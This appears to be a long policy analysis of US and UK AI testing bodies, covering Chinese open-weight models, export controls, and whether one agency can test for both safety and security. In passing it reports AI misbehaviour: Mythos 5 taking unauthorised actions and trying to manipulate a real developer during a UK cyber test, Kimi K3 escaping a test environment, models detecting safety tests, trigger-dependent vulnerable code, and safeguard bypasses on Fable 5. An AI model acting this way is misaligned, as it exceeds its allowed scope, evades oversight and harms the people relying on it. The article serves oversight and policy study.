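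On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The news led the NSA to warn the public sooner than even OpenAI and Anthropic had expected. The agency then issued guidelines telling companies to move towards post-quantum cryptography.

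In this case, officials acted before anyone had demonstrated an attack. That makes sense for encryption, because replacing it takes years and an adversary can store encrypted messages now to read later. Some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work. The mathematics alone could not establish who might gain the ability to break encryption.

The finding came from the companies' own research, not from a government benchmark. CAISI heard about it at the same stage as the NSA, but the NSA issued the warning. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and handle an encryption crisis. He also thinks the agency's hidden work on AI safety helped persuade Trump to choose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI.

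### Choosing models for government work

Test results could also help agencies decide which models to buy. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, with evaluations during procurement for USAi, a service that offers AI models to federal agencies. This is a stated plan for civilian procurement, and it does not show that an agency has rejected a model because of a CAISI score.

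DiMolfetta notes that the national security memorandum of June 2026 directed defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, and also encouraged them to buy from several companies. Tests could help an agency compare suppliers, but a long evaluation would conflict with the instruction to provide models quickly.

Politicians have also learned about models from demonstrations. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Anthropic showed committee members in May how Mythos finds software vulnerabilities. The committee said this reinforced how urgent it is to let federal cyber defenders use advanced American models. A demonstration can make a danger easier to grasp, but the company chooses the task and the audience does not see how often the model fails. A demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than a test with a fixed set of problems,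 especially when the company sells the model.

### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published "Beijing's AI Playbook", a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees spent seven months examining documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

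The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but American phone companies kept buying its products, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The committees think models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

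The three companies' records show how widely such models are used, which benchmarks cannot measure. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Both companies said they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so records of payments to those developers would not have revealed this use. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will be sent to China.

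The committees say the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" American ones no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cite Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, the name the report uses), with Mythos Preview. They also cite NIST's description of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

Anthropic's comparison supports the committees on only one skill, building complete attacks. NIST's statement compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so it does not show how far it is from the American frontier. CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 covers a wider range of cyber tasks and also supports the committees. The word "safely" in the assumption is more doubtful, since even a six-month lag gives defenders little time to fix their systems.

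The committees cite South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The analyst can answer most of the questions about this case: the attacker had the model, intended harm and got past the defences. But it is unclear how much uplift the model provided. If the same attacker could have broken in with older tools, the model made little difference. Investigators could look for signs of uplift in the speed of the attacks or in steps beyond the attacker's usual skills.

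### What could an ordinary evaluation miss?

The report's fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security firm CrowdStrike, gives an example. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek R1 to write payment software, and the model wrote secure code. When CrowdStrike added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, the code had severe flaws, including passwords or similar secrets written directly into the program.

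The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton also found that several newer Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as part of the US government, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

A standard coding benchmark would probably miss both problems, because its prompts don't mention Tibet or the US government. Random sampling would not help much either. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 500 random prompts has only about a 5% chance of including it. Testers do better if they guess possible triggers and send pairs of requests that differ only in the suspected trigger. They also have to repeat each pair many times, because the quality of a model's code can vary between attempts.

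Such a test can show that a model behaves differently, but not why. The developer might have planted the flaws on purpose, or training the model to avoid a political subject might have damaged its other work whenever that subject comes up. A company should avoid the code in either case, but the difference matters to an intelligence agency because deliberate sabotage would be evidence of hostile intent. Training records or communications between the developer and the government could show which explanation is right.

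Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. But *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost none of this ability a few months earlier and are only now approaching American ones. The committees' warning about ordinary evaluations therefore applies to American models too.

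Analysts cannot rely on Chinese developers' own safety results, because few are public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the time of release. The companies may have run other tests privately.

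### Evidence of military links

The House report includes an annex of less than a page headed "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force" (the Chinese military's cyber branch). Outsiders can't tell whether the report's separate classified annex contains stronger evidence about Zhipu, so they can't fully judge the committees' case on this point.

Model tests cannot show whether Chinese military hackers use GLM-5.3, because the model would get the same score either way. To link a model to the military, investigators need evidence such as contracts, shared staff or intercepted communications. The US Commerce Department has put Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3, on the Entity List, but the listing does not prove that a particular model serves the military.

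*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an earlier report by the House Select Committee on China, provides evidence about how data travels rather than how well the model performs. It found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated as a Chinese military company. This matters to people who use DeepSeek's own app, but much less to a company that runs the downloaded model on American servers.

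### The committees' recommendations

The House report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative;
- create a standard for recording where models come from;
- require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
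- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Other recommendations deal with sharing threat information, penalising distillation and working with allies. All of them are proposals that Congress or federal agencies would still have to adopt.

Systematic evaluation would be most useful where officials still have a choice. If the government barred every Chinese model from federal contracts, a good test result could not get one approved. Tests could still help a private company choose a model, or help officials decide which existing uses to replace first. A ban based on origin makes more sense if officials believe that hidden behaviour is too hard to find. But it would exclude harmless models, and the committees acknowledge that American developers do not yet offer an open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance.

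The evaluators would also have to decide which version to test. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, and extra training can add or remove a weakness. A CAISI result for the original model would be a useful warning, but it could not show that Airbnb's versions are free of weaknesses. With the bill of materials, a company could identify which products contain a model that later fails a test.

### Did a test lie behind Anthropic's designation?

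The committees fear that Chinese models could bring hidden weaknesses into American supply chains. The Pentagon had already designated an American developer, Anthropic, a supply chain risk in February 2026, but DiMolfetta attributes that decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. That explanation does not involve a test result. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

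Tests could have informed part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. For example, the two sides could have measured how often a model misidentifies a target and argued about what error rate is acceptable. Whether the military should use AI to watch Americans is a legal and political question, and a highly accurate model could strengthen the objection to such surveillance.

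The Pentagon's behaviour also suggests that poor performance was not the problem. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, got exceptions and kept using Mythos to test military networks. The exceptions do not prove that the Pentagon considered the model safe, since officials may accept some risk to use an unusually capable tool. The Pentagon could also have classified test results that count against Anthropic's models, but its dispute over the terms of use is enough to explain the designation.

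## How does the UK institute's security role differ from CAISI's?

UK AISI tests models for many of the same dangers as CAISI, and the British government renamed it to stress security. But ministers did not ask it to compare rival countries' models or oppose foreign regulation, and it still studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI. Unlike CAISI, it also depends on another country for access to most of the leading closed models, because they are American and the US government can restrict who tests them abroad.

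### The February 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, nearly four months before Lutnick created CAISI. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

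Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but also said that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The practical changes were mostly new or closer partnerships:

- A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.
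- The institute would assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which belongs to the Ministry of Defence.
- It would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

That June, Lutnick's statement similarly left out the earlier work on algorithmic discrimination. But Kyle's announcement included nothing like CAISI's tasks of assessing adversaries' systems and promoting American standards. He also spoke of protecting the citizens of allied countries as well as Britain's own.

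The British government also had commercial aims. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. A separate unit handled the agreement, but the government was now seeking economic benefits from a company whose models its institute tests.

### Did the research change?

The institute kept working on loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' wishes and they cannot stop it. Eight months after the renaming, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects, along with cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

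These subjects can overlap closely. One of the institute's 2026 experiments was set up to test hacking but also showed how well the models stayed within their instructions. Between July 25 and 28, the institute made 122 test runs with seven models on two simulated company networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The models were supposed to attack only the simulation. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), investigators found 19 actions that nobody had authorised. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer outside the test.

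In late November, the UK institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks as companies automate AI development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The directors also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. To show how far automation had gone, they noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

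Kyle's claim of continuity therefore holds up fairly well for testing and for research on control. CAISI's written tasks, by contrast, don't mention loss of control.

### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* puts the institute in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government and supports the prime minister. Responsibility for AI strategy also moved there. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce and appointed a personal adviser on AI.

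A different department handles export licensing. British exporters apply to the Export Control Joint Unit, which was part of the Department for Business and Trade. Burnham renamed that department and added science to its duties, and the official summary of his changes does not mention moving export licensing. The renamed department also took over the Cabinet Office unit that checks foreign investments for security risks.

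British officials would therefore have to take a test result from one department to another before it could affect a licence, whereas CAISI and BIS are in the same department. But UK AISI now has a much shorter route to the head of government than CAISI does.

The reorganisation may have made cyber defence harder to coordinate. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that cyber security policy had moved to a department where it is not part of the "primary remit". She questioned whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated, since UK AISI and the NCSC need to work closely together.

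The two governments have also treated publication differently. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* links CAISI's loss of influence to officials who wanted traditional security agencies to lead on AI. UK AISI has kept publishing its findings, including those from the July test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. But in a letter of September 7, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

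### Which British decisions have its findings changed?

Cyber defence is the clearest example. UK AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before Anthropic released them in June 2026. A minister told the House of Lords that the government then worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators because of the risks that the models, "Mythos in particular", might pose (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The NCSC and UK AISI also published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI.

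The minister did not say which test result led to which piece of advice. She said many basic protections also work against the new models' abilities, so some of the advice might have been the same without the tests. The test results could still have made the advice more urgent or helped officials decide whom to warn first.

The November letter also reached Burnham, who could act on it. He asked the institute to publish it on November 30, the day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his warning about self-improving AI to conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, so the letter was not his only source.

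Burnham made his decisions on cyber defence that day in response to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, rather than a test. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, and he ordered a review of every department's defences.

The Lords debate, Burnham's statement and the 2025 announcement do not mention any policing, defence or export decision based on the institute's findings. The announcement describes the planned work of the criminal misuse team and the partnership with Dstl. It also mentions a plan to ban AI tools made for producing child abuse images, but the government had announced that plan before it created the team.

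The Lords debate also showed that the institute can do little about a worrying result. One peer said the institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, including some that might reveal instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but neither confirmed nor denied the peer's account. That account is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak, since a narrower one could produce such instructions. If the peer was right, UK AISI could report the problem to Anthropic and advise British companies, but it could not delay the release.

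### Did the June controls cut off British testing?

The June 12 controls covered UK AISI's British staff, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The institute therefore very probably lost access that evening, unless Anthropic or the US government made a private exception.

British officials have been vague about the institute's access to the models. Four days after the shutdown, the minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with the US government, but she did not say whether the institute could still use them. On July 8 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the committee's transcript, shows that Narayan answered a broader question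 about British sovereignty without disputing Byrne's claim.

It is also unclear when UK AISI regained access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute was still allowed to test Mythos 5 while the model was limited to selected American organisations. That limited release began on June 26, so the institute may have regained access before Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. It had the model by July 25, when it began its tests on the simulated networks.

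Any interruption was therefore short, but it came when the two governments could have used a second opinion on Amazon's jailbreak and on the new classifier that Anthropic was training to block it. The institute's pre-launch tests could not provide one.

Access varied among other users outside the US government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later. But the letter did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

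### The second loss of access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting UK AISI test it first, though it gave access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*, describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic did not explain why it left the institute out. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier.

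By September 25, OpenAI was reportedly withholding new models from UK AISI too. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that the institute would not get to test either company's. British officials had already told the *Financial Times* that they feared a protectionist shift among American technology companies.

The US government seems to have played a larger part than that explanation suggests. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on October 11, citing *The Telegraph*, that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If so, the companies may have been following the government's wishes in September.

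If the institute lost access, its own research would be affected, British officials would have less warning of what a new model can do, and American officials would lose a second set of results to compare with CAISI's, like the one they had for GLM-5.2.

In July, the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, citing the restrictions on Anthropic's models and later ones on OpenAI's (eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). Narayan told Byrne's committee that Britain was not trying to spend large sums on its own frontier language model. He wanted it to secure enough foreign chips, buy from more suppliers and become indispensable in a few areas, including AI trust and safety. UK AISI's expertise could give Britain some leverage, but only while American developers and officials want the institute's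 help.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

UK AISI has no statutory power over models. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether it would get such powers. The minister, Feryal Clark (2025), answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. For example, a medical regulator could check an AI tool for hospitals. That approach is less useful for a frontier model's hacking abilities, which can cause harm in any sector and which testers ideally measure before anyone uses the model.

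Byrne's committee, by then renamed, took up this problem in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18. It praised the institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The ten gaps it listed in British law include:

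- no legal power to obtain models for testing;
- no duty on developers to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.

The committee wants targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, among other measures. Another committee had already asked in September for a dedicated law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. It covers issues beyond national security, including people's right to know when AI helps make decisions about them.

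A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have little effect on a model that a company offers only to selected American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If the US government required an export licence, the company would need American permission to comply with a British demand for access. Legal powers would help most when a developer is reluctant to allow testing and the US government does not object.

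In a November 30 statement, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by UK AISI, but did not propose an AI bill. The budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the statement does not give the institute's share.

Burnham's main plan is for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts check how developers manage those risks. UK AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. CAISI could oppose some of those standards, because its duties include resisting burdensome foreign regulation.

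## Can one body test for both safety and security?

CAISI and UK AISI began as safety institutes and later took on an explicit security mission. A single office that tests for both safety and security needs fewer experts than two separate offices would, and it gives developers one place to bring their models. But developers may share less information with it if a bad result can lead to an export control, and officials may classify findings that other scientists need to check.

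### The two missions

Safety testing is meant to keep a model from harming people through misuse, accidents or bad design. Security testing is meant to protect a country from hostile states, criminals and terrorists, and to help officials judge how strong a rival is.

| | Safety testing | Security testing |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Developers, regulators, businesses and the public | Intelligence analysts, defence planners and export officials |
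| Subjects mostly outside the other mission | Bias, accidents and harm to consumers | Foreign models, backdoors and adversaries' abilities |
| Need for secrecy | Usually low, because others have to check and use the results | Often high, because a result can help attackers or reveal intelligence |

A model that can attack computer networks is both a safety and a security concern. A safety tester wants the developer to block the attack, while a security tester wants to know which American networks it would work on. Both need to run much the same experiment first, but they may then write different reports. The developer needs a full record of how the model got past its safeguards, and a list of vulnerable government networks has to stay secret.

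An accident can also become a security problem. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna's letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). The researcher who reported the escape said the model was "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". A safety tester would ask why the model ignored the test's limits, while a security tester would ask whether an attacker could exploit the same behaviour.

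Some safety tests have little in common with security tests. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants harms people without any foreign adversary being involved, and testing it takes knowledge of employment law and realistic data about applicants. Searching a Chinese model for backdoors takes very different skills. The case for sharing staff is therefore much stronger for hacking, weapons and loss of control than for bias or consumer protection.

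### The case for one body

Few people can test frontier models well, and governments have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has about $15 million this year, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI's experts have a strong reputation, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, but there are hardly enough of them for one office. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, also warn that hiring and security clearances take too long for a crisis.

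Safety and security testing share many methods. Both need software that lets a model act as an agent, a fair budget for each task, and checks that the model is not underperforming. Two offices that built these separately would pay for them twice, and might get different scores for the same model just because they set it up differently.

Developers benefit from having a single point of contact, and NIST describes CAISI as filling that role for industry. A second tester also creates a second place from which someone could steal an unreleased model. Outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, according to Theo Bearman, one of the researchers whose views Rosen and O'Brien collected. Two agencies taking turns during the 30-day access period would each have about 15 days, while a joint team could use all 30.

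A combined body could also use classified knowledge to choose better tests. Suppose intelligence agencies learn that a criminal group is trying to break into a type of controller used in water treatment plants. Testers with clearances could add that controller to their tasks and publish a general score without explaining why they chose the controller. CAISI already works with the NSA through the TRAINS taskforce, but it leads only unclassified evaluations. A fully combined body would need its own secure computers and many more staff with clearances.

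### Would developers share less?

Developers have to weigh the benefits of early testing against the risk that it will lead to restrictions. Sharing a model makes commercial sense if:

value of early testing > extra risk of a restriction × cost of the restriction

Suppose early testing saves a developer $10 million by finding flaws before launch, but creates an extra 1% risk of an export control that would cost $2 billion in sales. The expected loss is $20 million, so the developer would do better to decline the testing.

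The extra risk may be much smaller than that, because a developer that avoids the government's testers can still face restrictions. CAISI and BIS were already separate offices in June 2026, and the finding that led to the controls on Anthropic came from Amazon. If the chance of a restriction is 1% with early testing and 0.8% without it, early testing adds $4 million to the expected loss, which is less than the developer saves.

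Developers' actions since June give some support to this reply. Anthropic promised to tell the government more about jailbreaks, and three companies told the NSA and CAISI about mathematics that might threaten encryption. The administration then asked the companies to pause that work, so disclosure did have a downside for them. Outsiders also can't see what developers have not disclosed.

Limiting how officials may use test results would address the problem more directly than a separate office. In American aviation, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them unless the reports involve accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could give developers a fixed time to repair any flaw they disclose, during which BIS could not restrict the model because of that flaw. Officials would need an exception for immediate dangers,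 but if it were too broad, developers would have little reason to trust the rule.

### What does secrecy cost?

Scientists find mistakes by reading and repeating one another's tests. Because CAISI listed the benchmarks it used for GLM-5.2, outsiders could see that a change of tests might explain part of why the lag appeared to narrow. If the report had been secret, they would have seen at most an estimate of the lag in months.

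Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the June 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports as a pause while the government carried out that month's executive order. Developers' documents also contain little about CAISI's work. Transformer notes that the test records that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies kept private. Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI needs more money, better access to models or different methods.

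Testers can often publish their method and overall result while keeping the details of an attack secret. Outside experts with clearances could then check the secret part. The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan for independent assessors to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, candidates for this role include MITRE's national security centre and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already work with the agencies that run the AI tests. These assessors could catch technical errors, but most scientists, including nearly all foreign ones, would still have to trust a small group with clearances.

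### Political pressure and the missing director

Officials who oversee a testing body may prefer some findings to others. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. CAISI wrote only that the models' weaknesses might pose a risk. The Commerce Department promotes American technology, so it benefits when its testers find that a foreign competitor's product is worse.

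There is no public evidence that CAISI changed a score to please him. The detailed results were public, so readers could compare them with his summary. Political pressure is harder to detect when it affects which models CAISI tests or which results it releases. The reported end of its findings on censorship in Chinese models may be an example, though an odd one, because those findings would have supported a tough policy on China.

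CAISI's directors have been more exposed to politics than its scores have. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days, and Transformer writes that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The reason for Chris Fall's departure three months later is less clear. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that he was resigning. Khanna's August letter first calls it a resignation too, but later cites public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors.

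Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the departures by September 1. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. Khanna is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but the short terms of both directors are documented. A director who could lose the job over an unwelcome result has a reason to delay or soften that result.

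Separating safety from security would not solve this, since a minister could dismiss the head of a separate safety office just as easily. A security mission may even give a testing body some protection. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped much of the old safety institute's programme but kept its tests for cyberattacks and weapons, which defence and intelligence agencies also wanted.

Congress could protect CAISI's director by setting a fixed term and allowing CAISI to publish without the Commerce Secretary's approval. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that offers weaker protection. The bill would write CAISI into law but have the Secretary appoint its director. Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help insulate it from political influence. Doing so would make CAISI harder to abolish but would do much less to stop a Secretary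 from replacing its director.

### Does security crowd out other harms?

CAISI's written tasks no longer include algorithmic discrimination, and a bill published by House Science Committee Republicans could narrow its attention further. The bill would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST to measure the risks of AI, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The word "including" means the center could also measure other risks, but a director with a small budget would probably start with the two the bill names.

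Work on one security threat can also crowd out work on others. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold for covered frontier models, and Bearman warns that the government could therefore miss chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, as well as models that speed up AI research.

Other agencies can deal with many of the harms that a security tester leaves out, and Britain intends to handle most AI products this way. A labour regulator, for example, already knows hiring law and, unlike CAISI, can usually order a company to change its product.

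Loss of control has no obvious regulator, so it would suffer more from neglect by a combined body than risks that have one. UK AISI has continued to study loss of control under a name that stresses security, which suggests that one body can do both, but it also has much more money than CAISI. Congress could reserve part of CAISI's budget for this work. A separate safety office would need the same commitment, because Congress could create one and then barely fund it.

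### Will foreign partners trust the results?

CAISI's duties include helping the United States dominate international standards, so foreign officials have reason to wonder whether its tests favour American companies. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same American model on narrow cyber tasks, and the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together.

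Outsiders can also repeat tests of open-weight Chinese models, but they have to rely more on trust for results on closed American models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has lost trust before because of its work with the NSA.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG scandal

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. An attacker who can predict the numbers a computer will generate may be able to work out its keys and read its messages.

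The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that follow special rules of arithmetic. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result was practically impossible with known methods. The standard supplied two points, P and Q. The generator starts with a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies P by s and keeps the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, t.
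2. It multiplies Q by t and outputs the horizontal coordinate of that result, without its first 16 bits.

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point tQ. Multiplying it by d gives:

d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP

The horizontal coordinate of tP is the generator's next secret number. The person can check the guess against the next output and then predict every later output. The numbers look almost random to anyone who does not know d.

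The NSA supplied P and Q without showing how it had chosen them. In 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked a contractor working on the standard where Q had come from. In an email that NIST released years later, the contractor replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way others could verify, and that he could not discuss this publicly.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described how such a backdoor would work. They could not prove that anyone knew d, and NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption. The *Times* linked those efforts to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it, and in 2015 NIST removed it from the standard. The NSA has never acknowledged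 a backdoor, so the case that one exists rests on the design, the unexplained points and the leaked documents.

NIST's advisory committee asked a panel of outside experts to review what had gone wrong. In 2014 the panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers. It thought NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to judge and reject it. In 2016 NIST adopted new rules for developing cryptographic standards, based on principles such as transparency, openness and technical merit. That year it also invited researchers around the world to compete to design post-quantum cryptography, and it published the first resulting standards in 2024. Some distrust remained, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records about the NSA's part in that contest.

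Publication helped in the Dual_EC_DRBG case, because Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness by reading the standard. But NIST acted only after six more years and a leak. An AI tester therefore needs a duty to respond to serious criticism as well as to publish. It also needs enough experts to question the NSA's advice, which is difficult on CAISI's budget. The October 2026 guidance on AI incidents names the NSA as an author, so readers at least know the agency took part. Outsiders have no comparable chance to check the NSA's work on the classified threshold for covered frontier models.

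A biased AI test would mislead officials and buyers, whereas the backdoor could have exposed the messages of people who relied on the standard. The harm from a biased test can still be serious if officials use the result to restrict a model or approve one for military use.

### Who tests, who decides and who may publish?

Governments could organise the work in at least four ways:

| Design | Who tests | Who decides on restrictions | Who may publish |
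|---|---|---|---|
| One body with internal separation | Civil and classified teams that share methods | BIS or another agency | The civil team, by default |
| Separate civil and classified testers | CAISI and the NSA, for example | BIS or another agency | The civil tester, while the classified one mostly reports in secret |
| Independent agency | The agency's own staff | Existing regulators | The agency, without a minister's approval |
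| Regulator in the Commerce Department | Government staff or licensed private organisations | The regulator or the Commerce Secretary | Whoever the law allows |

A single body with two teams would make the best use of scarce staff. The civil team could build the tests and publish most of the results, while the classified team added secret tasks. Written rules could specify which findings go to BIS and how long a developer has to respond before they are sent. But the separation would depend on the officials above both teams, who could order everyone to stop publishing.

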